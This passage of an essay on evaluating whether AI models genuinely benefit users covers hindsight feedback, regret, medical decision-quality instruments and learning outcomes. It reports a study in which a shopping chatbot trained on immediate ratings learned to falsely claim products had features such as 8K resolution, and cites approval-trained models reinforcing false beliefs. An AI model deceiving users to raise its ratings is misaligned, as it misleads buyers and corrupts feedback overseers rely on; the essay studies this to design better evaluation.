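Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the researchers may have had few civil tweets from opponents to include. Still, some people may want to hear mostly from their own side even on reflection, and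 a system that follows their considered judgement would show them mostly those views.

The most direct test for personalization comes from Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to build one recommender for ideal preferences, which was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and another for actual preferences, which was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

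They then tested the recommenders on 6,488 new people. In the 2,504 cases where the two would have made different suggestions, people chose to read the article matched to their actual preferences 52% of the time, and the one matched to their ideal preferences 40% of the time. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the actual-preference articles more (4.02 against 3.52) but felt better off after reading the ideal-preference ones (3.91 against 3.20). They would also pay about 19% more for the service that recommended ideal-preference articles.

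The second verdict does not obviously deserve more weight. The people who read about the scandal had a better time, and finance tips improve someone's finances only if they act on them. Those who read the tips may have said they were better off because that is what people are supposed to say about finance tips. Kleinberg and colleagues don't settle this, since they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The best reply comes from *Digital Addiction*, in which people voluntarily restricted their own future use. The restrictions lasted for weeks, which is hard to explain as a wish to sound respectable.

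### Asking later, and asking about regret

The simplest way to collect a considered judgement is to ask the user again later. A day's delay may be enough for a restaurant recommendation, while career advice may need years. Researchers who can't wait sometimes ask people to imagine the future instead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked four replies to people seeking advice online, first by overall quality and then by their long-term impact if the person followed the advice for the next few months. The second ranking is based on the right criterion, but it is still a prediction, and the raters were not the people who needed the advice.

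Another approach is to ask about regret, as medical trials do after patients choose a treatment. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, define regret as a comparison between what a person did and an imagined alternative that would have been better. They followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them after 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. In an analysis that included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using productivity apps, when they presumably should have been doing something else.

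Participants reported both the gap and the regret themselves, so a person in a bad mood may have exaggerated both. But the result fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a long session is a problem only if it runs past the point where the user, on reflection, wanted to stop. An assistant's developer could ask whether a conversation went on longer than the user intended, since its length alone would not show this.

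Regret also counts against an assistant only if the assistant contributed to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for regret in real conversations with AI, and counted it only when the user had already acted and linked the regretted action to the AI's influence. A remark such as "I'm so stupid" was not enough, because the person might be using the AI to talk through an older problem. These rules avoid blaming the assistant for every bad decision its users mention, but they miss anyone who regretted following its advice and never told it.

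### Training on hindsight

Developers can use considered judgements to train an assistant as well as to evaluate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on people's ratings, when the assistant's task is to give advice. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out, and the assistant has just supplied much of the information behind that prediction.

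They express the difference as two ways to value a conversation:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, s is the true state of the world (such as what features a television has), and U(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect from acting on z if the world is in state s. The foresight value takes s from b(z), the user's own beliefs, which the conversation has influenced. The hindsight value takes s from P, the estimate of a separate model that was not given the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

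Liang and colleagues tried both kinds of feedback on a shopping chatbot. A language model played a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature and asked the chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. The customer then bought one of the products or none, and judged which of two such conversations was better. In the hindsight version, the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before judging.

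The researchers scored the true benefit of each decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1. As the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true benefit both rose.

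Two hundred real people then tried chatbots trained in each way:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

Judged by the first row, the two chatbots are equally good. The later ratings clearly separate them, in the same order as their true benefit.

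The study by Liang and colleagues is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a serious failure, but its task was unusually favourable to hindsight. The researchers told participants what to look for, and a single fact showed whether they had got it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. Participants also changed their minds because they received new information, and time to think would not have had the same effect. Someone who scrolls for too long already knows what they are giving up, but a customer who has heard a false claim about a television can think about it for a week without finding out that it is false.

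### When people misjudge their own reasons

People's considered answers can be wrong even about themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when an assistant should offer to draft an email. They showed each of 50 people 15 pairs of invented work situations and asked which situation in each pair they would rather have AI help with. The situations differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Participants then ranked these four features by importance.

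The participants ranked urgency first, but it had no overall relationship with their choices. Effort was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.60. A rule with weights based on the participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, slightly fewer than a rule that weighted all four features equally (58.9%). A rule with weights based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%. Lai and colleagues conclude that developers should learn from what users do instead of asking them what they want.

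That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Participants ranked urgency only just ahead of effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the researchers' rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The researchers also seem to have tested the choice-based weights on the same choices they came from, which would make those weights look more accurate than they are. Urgency may also have had an effect that doesn't show up in an average. Among the urgent emails, participants wanted help more with routine requests than with unfamiliar ones, although this difference was not statistically significant.

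Urgency came up in 20.3% of the reasons people gave immediately after a choice and in 66% of their reflections at the end. The final reflections covered nearly three times as many themes on average, which could explain most of the increase. It may not mean that reflection made people's accounts less accurate.

The study does show that it is risky to ask people to generalize about their own preferences. Users have to do that to answer a question like "When would you like help?" on a settings page. They don't have to do it to say whether a particular draft was useful, or to answer the questions that Khambatta and Liang and their colleagues asked people about an article they had read or a purchase they had made. A person can know that they regret an evening without knowing why they spent it that way. Relying on behaviour wouldn't solve the problem either. Lai and colleagues' participants chose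 between imaginary situations and never received a draft, so their choices can't show which drafts would have helped.

### When the user never sees the alternative

Considered judgement is hardest to defend when the user has reflected and seen the results but still doesn't know what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city, moves on its advice and is content two years later. They might have been much happier if they had stayed. Asking whether they regret the move will not reveal this, because people regret a choice only when they can picture a better one. Conversely, good advice followed by bad luck can look like bad advice. Two years of using the assistant may also have changed what the person wants.

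Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the reflective self knows both v, the average value of the content, and W, the value of doing something else. This assumption is plausible for someone deciding whether to spend another hour watching videos. But a student with one tutor may know neither how much they are learning from that tutor nor how much they would have learned from a different one.

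The problem appears even in Liang and colleagues' simple shop. Buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, but participants who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, that person would have had no reason to lower their rating.

Sometimes the user can try the alternative. The people who left Facebook for four weeks valued it less afterwards. A developer could similarly switch users to the generic version of an assistant for a few weeks, then ask which version they would rather keep. This suits tasks that people repeat and whose results they can recognize. It would not help the student if both tutors felt equally instructive, or someone deciding whether to take a job offer, because they can't make the same decision twice.

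A simulation could describe what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can improve training even when they contain errors, because the assistant cannot influence them and so gains nothing by deceiving the user. But removing the incentive to deceive does not make a prediction accurate. A model can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can only guess what someone's life would have been like in another city, and no one can check that guess.

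For decisions like this, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant helped. An evaluator can learn more from the quality of the decision.

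## The case for decision quality, as medicine measures it

Doctors and patients often face the same problem as the person who moved to another city on an assistant's advice. A patient who has an operation never finds out how the other treatment would have gone. Health researchers have therefore spent more than twenty years testing ways to improve the decision itself and checking whether patients understood their options and received the one that suited them. Studies of patient satisfaction show why these researchers want more than a rating.

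### What patients' ratings reward

Viruses cause most respiratory infections in adults, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied 8,437 telemedicine visits for such infections. The doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66% of visits, another drug in 15% and nothing in 18%, according to a summary for clinicians from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Patients gave the top rating to 91% of visits ending with an antibiotic and 72% of those ending with no prescription. A doctor whose pay depended on ratings would have a reason to prescribe drugs that patients did not need.

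The gap was smaller at a telemedicine company that trained its clinicians to explain why an antibiotic would not help. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 rated visits there. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in only 15% of them. Patients gave top ratings to 97.7% of visits with an antibiotic and 92.4% of visits with no prescription, a gap of about 5 points instead of 19. The two studies covered different periods and illnesses, so training may not explain the whole difference. Visits without a prescription were still about three times as likely to get less than five stars.

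*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) found that the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for age, income, illness and other differences. The study followed 36,428 American adults for an average of 3.9 years after a national survey asked them how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and how they rated their care overall. The most satisfied quarter also spent more on prescription drugs and had higher odds of a hospital stay. Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm.

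Ron Hays, a health researcher who helped develop the survey questions, raised several objections in *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (2015). Sicker patients are more likely to die, and they may also be more satisfied because they need more information and get more of their doctors' time. The estimate would also mean that a good experience with doctors is more dangerous than a major chronic disease, which is hard to believe. More than half of the people in the most satisfied quarter reported worse experiences a year later, so one survey is a poor measure of patients' experiences over years of care.

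*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, by Xu, Hays and others, reanalysed the data and separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not, such as deaths from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Satisfaction had a statistically significant link only with the deaths that care could not have prevented, which suggests that the most satisfied patients were already sicker in ways the survey had missed. But the estimates for the two groups were almost the same, at 23% and 26% higher risk. Only 21% of the deaths were preventable, so the analysis could easily have missed a real link among them.

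Fenton's group replied with a larger study, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which covered 92,952 people and counted deaths within two years. When the researchers adjusted only for characteristics such as age, sex and income, satisfaction was not associated with death. When they also adjusted for health, the odds of death were 57% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied. They argue that illness therefore can't explain the link, because the link appeared only after they adjusted for health.

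That argument has a weakness, because the health measures that produced the link were patients' own reports. If some people rate both their doctors and their health generously, a satisfied patient who reports average health may be sicker than a dissatisfied patient who reports the same. Adjusting for reported health could then create the link by itself. The link also appeared only in women, which the researchers had not predicted.

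Most other research points the other way. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed dozens of studies and found that better patient experiences often went with better clinical results and more of the recommended care. In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, patients of doctors who provided more low-value care did not rate their care more highly. So it is unlikely that satisfying patients generally harms them.

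The antibiotic studies support a narrower concern, that patients may reward a treatment they cannot evaluate. Anhang Price and colleagues, who defend patient surveys, accept a similar limit in *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?* (2015). They argue that patients are the best source on whether care was respectful and responsive, but that technical quality needs other measures.

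### Choices that health outcomes cannot settle

A researcher who distrusts ratings could measure health instead. This works well when everyone wants the same thing, such as to survive an infection. It works less well for severe osteoarthritis, in which a hip or knee joint deteriorates and becomes painful. Replacing the joint usually reduces the pain, but it is major surgery. About 7% of patients are dissatisfied after a total hip replacement, and 12% after a total knee replacement. One patient may accept the risks to go hiking again, while another with the same X-ray would rather manage with exercise and painkillers. A researcher cannot tell from average pain scores after surgery which of them should have had it.

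The choice of surgery for early breast cancer depends even more on values. On average, women live equally long after removal of the breast (a mastectomy) or removal of only the tumour (a lumpectomy) followed by radiation. The options differ in how the woman looks afterwards, in the need for radiation and in the chance that cancer returns in the breast. *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012) points out that a hospital's mastectomy rate does not show whether the right patients are having the operation.

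For choices like these, medical guidelines often recommend shared decision-making, in which the clinician contributes knowledge of the options, the patient contributes their goals, and they decide together. In a common three-step version, the clinician explains that there is a choice and that the patient has a part in it, compares the options, and then helps the patient weigh them.

Decision quality measures how well informed patients are and how well their treatments match what matters most to them, under a definition endorsed by an international group of clinicians, patients and researchers. The match between treatments and what matters to patients is called concordance. Neither part of the definition depends on how the treatment turns out, so a patient whose treatment goes badly can still have made a good decision.

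### How to score a decision

The Hip/Knee Decision Quality Instrument, which Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) evaluated in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, turns this definition into a short questionnaire. A Danish trial by Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, used it as follows:

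1. A week after seeing the surgeon, the patient answers five multiple-choice questions. One asks how many of 100 people will have less hip pain after a hip replacement, with 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options.
2. The patient counts as well informed if they score above 60%, which takes at least four correct answers.
3. The patient says whether they prefer surgery, prefer non-surgical treatment or are unsure.
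4. The researchers check medical records six months after the consultation to see which treatment the patient received. An unsure patient counts as a mismatch, whatever the treatment.

The final score is all or nothing:

good decision = 1 if (correct answers / 5) > 0.6 and preference = treatment received

good decision = 0 otherwise

Ruth and Omar are two invented patients. Ruth scores 1 because she answers four questions correctly, says she prefers surgery and has it, even though the wound becomes infected and her knee still hurts a year later. Omar also prefers surgery and has it, and he is delighted with his new knee, but he scores 0 because he answers only three questions correctly.

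That is a reasonable verdict on Ruth, who understood the odds and was unlucky. Whether Omar passes depends on where the researchers set the passing score. In *Assessing the quality of shared decision making for elective orthopedic surgery*, a survey of American patients, Valentine, Cha and colleagues (2021) used a similar questionnaire but accepted a score of exactly 60% for joint replacement, so Omar would have passed. For spine surgery they accepted 40%.

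The rule for unsure patients is also debatable. Someone who understands both options, finds them about equally attractive and decides to wait may be acting sensibly, but the instrument scores that decision as 0.

Sepucha and colleagues' breast cancer instrument measures concordance using patients' goals instead of a stated preference. Patients rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted, for example, to keep the breast, to remove it for peace of mind or to avoid radiation. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that used these ratings and the stage of the cancer to predict whether each patient had received a mastectomy. Each extra point for wanting the breast removed multiplied the odds of mastectomy by 1.88, and each extra point for wanting to keep it multiplied them by 0.79. A patient's treatment counted as matching her goals if she had a mastectomy and the model gave her at least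 a 50% chance of one, or if she had a lumpectomy and the model gave her less than a 50% chance of mastectomy. By this standard, 89% of patients had treatment that matched their goals.

This method doesn't require patients to name a treatment, but it infers which treatment "matches" a goal from the treatments patients actually received. If surgeons had persuaded most women who feared radiation to have the wrong operation, the model would have counted that operation as the match.

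### What decision aids improve

Much of the evidence on decision quality comes from trials of decision aids. These are booklets, videos or websites that set out a choice, give the evidence on each option and help people clarify what they value. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research network Cochrane, combined 209 randomized trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could include general information.

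| Measure | Effect of decision aids | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 trials, high certainty |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 trials, high certainty |
| Informed choice that matched values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 trials, moderate certainty |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference (−1.23 points, 95% interval −3.05 to 0.59) | 22 trials, high certainty |

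If 40 of 100 people given usual care would make an informed choice that matched their values, a ratio of 1.75 means 70 of 100 would do so with a decision aid. That is a large improvement, although the trials measured such choices in different ways.

At least one successful aid was personalized. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) tested an aid that used AI and patients' own reports of their health. Among 129 people considering knee replacement, it improved decision quality, satisfaction and physical function compared with educational material alone. The comparison group did not receive a generic version of the aid, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from personalization.

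### Why regret did not change

The Cochrane review found no reduction in regret among people who used decision aids, although one might expect less regret if the aids help people choose better. Its estimate is fairly precise, so a large reduction is unlikely.

One possible reason is that most patients have little regret to begin with, which leaves little room for their scores to improve. Sepucha and colleagues surveyed breast cancer patients about two and a half years after their decision. Among those whose treatment matched their goals, 91% said they would probably or definitely have the same surgery again, compared with 85% of those whose treatment did not match, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated their confidence in the decision at about 9.1 out of 10.

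Information may also lower regret for some people, by steering them away from a treatment they would have regretted, and raise it for others, by showing them exactly what they gave up. If both happen, average regret could stay the same even though the choices improved.

It is also possible that the aids improved test scores and stated values without improving anything that patients later cared about. The regret results do not rule this out, but they offer some reassurance. The reviewers treated regret as a possible harm of decision aids, and learning more about the risks did not leave people noticeably more regretful.

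Surveys of patients may overstate how much information prevents regret. *Shared decision-making and the lessons learned about decision regret in cancer patients* reports that regret is strongly related to whether patients think their decision was well informed. But these patients were looking back, and someone whose treatment went badly may conclude that the doctor should have told them more. Randomized trials are less open to this problem, which is a reason to give the Cochrane result more weight.

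Regret alone is therefore weak evidence about an assistant's advice, and an evaluator would also need to find out what the person knew when they chose.

### When choices change but the score does not

The Danish trial found no improvement in decision quality, although the two groups made noticeably different choices. Pedersen and colleagues randomly assigned 20 surgeons to continue as usual or to use a booklet during consultations about hip or knee replacement. The booklet compared surgical and non-surgical treatment, with simplified statistics and patients' stories. Surgeons who used it also had three hours of training in shared decision-making. The analysis covered 581 patients.

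| Result | Booklet | Usual consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | 43% | 44% |
| Well informed | 58% | 58% |
| Preferred surgery and received it | 60% | 72% |
| Preferred non-surgical treatment and received it | 11% | 2% |
| Scheduled for surgery at the start | 65% | 87% |
| Had surgery within six months | 79% | 88% |

These percentages are estimates that allow for differences between surgeons. The six-month difference in surgery was not statistically significant.

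The third and fourth rows show how the choices could differ while the score stayed the same. Fewer patients in the booklet group wanted surgery and got it, but more wanted to avoid surgery and did. The two rows add up to 71% in one group and 74% in the other, so about the same share of each group got what they preferred. The instrument measures whether the treatment matched the patient's preference, whichever treatment the patient preferred.

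This is partly a strength, since a measure of decision quality should not rest on the assumption that less surgery is better. But it also means the score does not show which group chose more wisely. The score would not rise if the booklet helped some patients realize they could manage without an operation, or fall if it put off patients who would have benefited from one.

The booklet may not have caused the difference in planned surgery. The surgeons enrolled their own patients and knew which group they were in, so they may have selected different people. Knee patients in the booklet group reported better health at the start, with a median of 65 out of 100 compared with 50 in the usual group.

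Pedersen and colleagues call their result inconclusive. The data were compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in the rate of good decisions to a 20% increase. Many patients had already tried other treatments and arrived wanting surgery, and they first saw the booklet during the consultation, which left little time to think about it. The surgeons in the usual group may also have explained more than they normally would because they knew about the trial. The result does not contradict the Cochrane review, which found benefits on average across many kinds of aid.

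### Whether good decisions go with better health

Valentine and colleagues found mixed evidence that good decisions and good health go together. They surveyed 646 people about five months after hip, knee or spine surgery at four American hospitals. Joint replacement patients who had made a good decision by the instrument's standard improved more in physical health and physical function than those who had not. Among spine patients, good decisions had no significant association with general physical health, and those who had made them improved slightly less in physical function.

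Even the encouraging half is hard to interpret. Everyone surveyed had already had surgery, so concordance just meant saying they preferred surgery. A person whose new hip works well is probably more likely to say that than someone still in pain, so the good result may have produced the good score, rather than the other way round. The researchers' model, which also included age, sex, race and how much the surgeon had discussed the choice, accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much joint replacement patients' physical health improved.

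The spine result may have a similar problem. Valentine and colleagues suggest that it came from the way they selected patients. They cite an earlier study that questioned people before treatment, included some who did not have surgery, and found a strong positive relationship.

Decision quality therefore should not serve as a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later, more important one. The better reason to measure it is that people have an interest in understanding their options and acting on their own goals, whether or not this makes them healthier.

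### Who chooses the facts

A test of whether someone is "informed" depends on which facts its designers consider essential. Sepucha and colleagues asked 88 breast cancer professionals to check their questions, and 76% said the questions covered the key facts very or extremely well. But only 77% of the professionals agreed with the answer key about which treatment carries a higher risk of cancer returning in the breast.

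Patients and experts may also want different information. In *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure an informed choice. They mention a surgical trial in which 88% of patients wanted to know how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details. In a British study of breast-screening leaflets, experts wanted precise statistics, while members of the public preferred simple explanations.

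A short test can also miss the most basic fact, that there is a choice. In Valentine and colleagues' survey, 57% of joint replacement patients said their surgeon had not discussed non-surgical options. Yet 70% met the standard for a good decision, so at least a quarter of the patients must have met it without that discussion. Some may have heard about the alternatives from another doctor, but the score does not show this.

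Which facts a decision aid includes can change what people want, so two accurate aids could lead the same person to different decisions. In *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making*, 184 healthy women imagined having breast cancer and chose between a lumpectomy and a mastectomy. Half received a standard decision aid, and the other half received one that also described how patients felt about their surgery afterwards, including regret. The extra information roughly tripled the odds of choosing the operation that patients regretted less, but the sample was small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

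### Whether an adviser can produce the agreement

An adviser can raise concordance by fitting the option to the person or by persuading the person to want the option. Suppose that, after a balanced explanation, 50 of 100 patients would prefer surgery, 40 would prefer to avoid it and 10 would be unsure. A surgeon who gives every patient with a preference what they want achieves concordance of 90%. Another surgeon persuades all 100 to want surgery, operates on them all and achieves 100%. The second surgeon scores higher partly because unsure patients count as failures on the instrument, and persuasion leaves no one unsure.

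The knowledge questions give some protection, because patients who believe false claims should get some answers wrong. But a patient could answer all five correctly and still have heard about surgery only from people who were happy with it. Emphasis and tone may matter as much as the facts, and an assistant that knows a user's fears and habits may be especially good at choosing both.

A sensible precaution is to record the person's goals before the advice begins. The evaluator can then check whether the final choice serves those goals, as well as whether it matches the preference the person states afterwards. Goals such as avoiding radiation or keeping monthly bills low are harder to change unnoticed than a preference for a particular product.

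Good advice sometimes changes what people want, so a change of goals doesn't prove manipulation. For example, a patient may put a quick recovery first until they learn that the quicker treatment is more likely to fail. Evaluators could look for patterns across many users. If people who start with similar goals end up wanting whatever earns the adviser the most money, the adviser is probably shaping their preferences.

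### Scoring an assistant's advice on a loan or a job

Loans suit this method well because many of the relevant facts have definite answers. Suppose someone wants to borrow £10,000 at a fixed annual rate of 8% and asks an assistant whether to repay it over three years or five:

| Loan | Monthly payment | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | £313 | £11,281 |
| Five years | £203 | £12,166 |

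The longer loan costs £885 more in total but £110 less each month. A borrower who wants to pay as little as possible overall, and can afford £313 a month, should take the shorter loan. A borrower who can't spare more than £250 a month needs the longer one, or should consider borrowing less.

Before the conversation, the evaluator would ask what the borrower wants from the loan and what they can afford. Afterwards, the borrower would answer a few questions without the assistant's help, such as how much they would repay in total, what happens if they miss a payment, whether they can repay early and whether they had a cheaper alternative. Debt advisers and former borrowers could choose these questions together, so that neither the company selling the loan nor the one selling the assistant decided what counted as informed. The evaluator would later check which loan the borrower took. A good decision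 would require both an adequate score on the questions and a loan that served the borrower's original goals, or revised goals they could explain.

A developer would need a fairly large study to compare two assistants this way, because a pass-or-fail score gives little information about each person. The study would need nearly 400 users per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in good decisions from 50% to 60%. A large company could manage that for high-stakes advice.

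A job offer is harder to assess. The evaluator can test whether the user knows the salary, the notice period, the cost of housing nearby and the commute time. But nobody has figures for how many people like this user would be happier in that job, whereas surgeons can use records of many similar operations to say how many of 100 patients will have less pain. An assistant that invented such a figure would leave the user less informed, even if the decision felt easier. The knowledge questions should therefore include what nobody can predict, and the scoring should allow the user to remain unsure or ask the employer for more time.

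Decision quality is also of little use when the person has no decision to make, as when a student asks for help with algebra. The evaluator then has to measure how much the student learned.

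## The case for measured outcomes, as tested in learning

A student who asks for help with algebra usually needs to be able to do algebra afterwards. According to the outcome view, an assistant succeeds only if something measurable improves for its user, such as a test score, a blood-pressure reading or the size of a debt. The user's opinion of the assistant is at most a clue to whether that has happened.

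*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for training assistants on measures close to this. It cites evidence that models trained to win users' approval are about 40% more likely to reinforce incorrect beliefs than models without that training. It proposes rewarding lasting results, such as people continuing to reach their goals and having fewer regrets. Regret is still the user's own judgment, though, and in the trials of decision aids it barely changed even when people became much better informed. A stricter version of the view would count only whether people reach their goals.

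Outcomes are harder to fake than a good impression. An assistant can raise its rating by agreeing with the user, but agreement will not help the user pass an exam taken alone. Outcomes also help with a problem that considered judgement could not solve: users never see what would have happened without the assistant. If researchers randomly give the assistant to some people and not to others, the second group's outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the first group without it.

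Learning is the best place to test this view. Researchers can take the assistant away and see what the student can do alone, and they get results within weeks. Students on the same course also mostly need the same thing, unlike patients deciding whether to have a knee replaced. Because students often rate their teachers, researchers can compare those ratings with test scores.

### How researchers measure learning

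Learning gains on different tests are hard to compare, because five points may be a lot on one and very little on another. Researchers therefore usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which describes how widely students' scores are spread:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. That is a good result in education. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 for randomized trials in schools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of tutoring programmes at about 0.3.

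The test's content and timing also matter. Transfer is the ability to apply what students have learned to problems they have not practised. Delayed retention is what they can still do days, weeks or months later. Both are harder than repeating a problem five minutes after seeing the answer, and both are closer to the purpose of learning.

### Why effective study can feel like failure

Students' own sense of progress is a poor guide to how well they have learned. The psychologist Robert Bjork distinguishes retrieval strength, how easily a memory comes to mind now, from storage strength, how firmly it has taken hold. Rereading a page raises retrieval strength quickly, so the material feels familiar and the student feels ready. Trying to recall the page with the book shut is slower and produces mistakes, but it builds more storage strength. Bjork calls such methods desirable difficulties. Others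 include spacing out practice and mixing different kinds of problems.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students study a passage four times, while others studied it once and then tried three times to recall it. Five minutes later, the first group remembered 83% of the ideas and the second 71%. A week later, the first group remembered 40% and the second 61%. The students who only reread had been more confident that they would remember the passage. Anyone judging the two methods by the students' confidence or by the immediate test would have chosen the one that worked worse after a week.

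A tutor that explains everything smoothly may leave students thinking they understand more than they do, as rereading can. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, cite this illusion as a reason to distrust students' reports. But of ten recent papers they examined that tested AI teaching systems on real students, nine relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported learning.

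Harvard's *Lessons in learning* describes the best-known classroom test of the idea, which took place in an introductory physics course. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues left the teaching unchanged for the first 11 weeks. In the twelfth week, a random half of the students had a class built around active participation, while the other half heard a polished lecture with the same content. The groups swapped for a later class. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. They scored higher after the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures.

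*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019) suggests that students at first took their effort as a sign that they were learning badly. It warns that universities could end up promoting worse teaching if they choose methods by how much students feel they have learned.

A similar trial in a medical school found the opposite about students' feelings. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) had 146 second-year students attend a lecture on one day and an interactive session on another, in random order. For each topic, both formats used the same slides and clinical cases. In the interactive sessions, teams of four to six had a minute or two to discuss each question before the instructor explained the answer. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the interactive sessions, and their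 feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher.

The medical students had worked in teams the year before and got an explanation after every attempt, so the effort may have been too brief to discourage them. The physics students started a new method after 11 weeks of lectures. How well an instructor runs the class probably also matters. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (Park, Harlow and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 4,257 students in 25 science and engineering classes. In the active classes, 67.5% felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in the lecture classes. Students also thought that instructors in the active classes ran group work better, and the researchers estimate that without this the gap would have been about 12 points instead of 9.5. They did not assign students to classes at random, so other differences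 may have contributed.

An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the illusion by assuming that whatever feels worse teaches more. Students' judgments may also be right on average but wrong for particular students. In the medical trial, students in the upper half of the class by earlier grades felt they had learned 0.48 standard deviations more in the interactive sessions, but their scores were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The lower half felt a similar gain in learning, but the sessions raised their scores by 0.43 standard deviations more than the upper half's.

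As students gain experience, their feelings about a class may better match their results. According to Deslauriers, overall course evaluations went up in all the Harvard courses that his group converted to active learning. This gives some support for asking students again later, at least when they have seen their results.

### Whether students give good teachers high ratings

Universities have collected student ratings of teachers for decades, which allows a larger test. When many sections of a course take the same exam under different teachers, researchers can compare each teacher's ratings with the students' scores. Early reviews of these studies found small to moderate correlations. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Gonzalez reanalysed those reviews in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017) and found that small studies had produced most of the apparent link. The large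 studies showed little or no correlation, as did an updated analysis of all the studies.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West measured how students at the US Air Force Academy did in later courses. The academy assigns students to professors at random for its core courses and then requires them to take more advanced ones. Professors who raised their students' scores in the current course tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in the follow-on courses. One possible reason is that these professors taught closely to the exam.

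The ratings favored the wrong professors, and the exam at the end of the course would have done the same. A measured outcome can therefore mislead in the same way as an opinion if it is measured too early.

### What remains when the AI is gone

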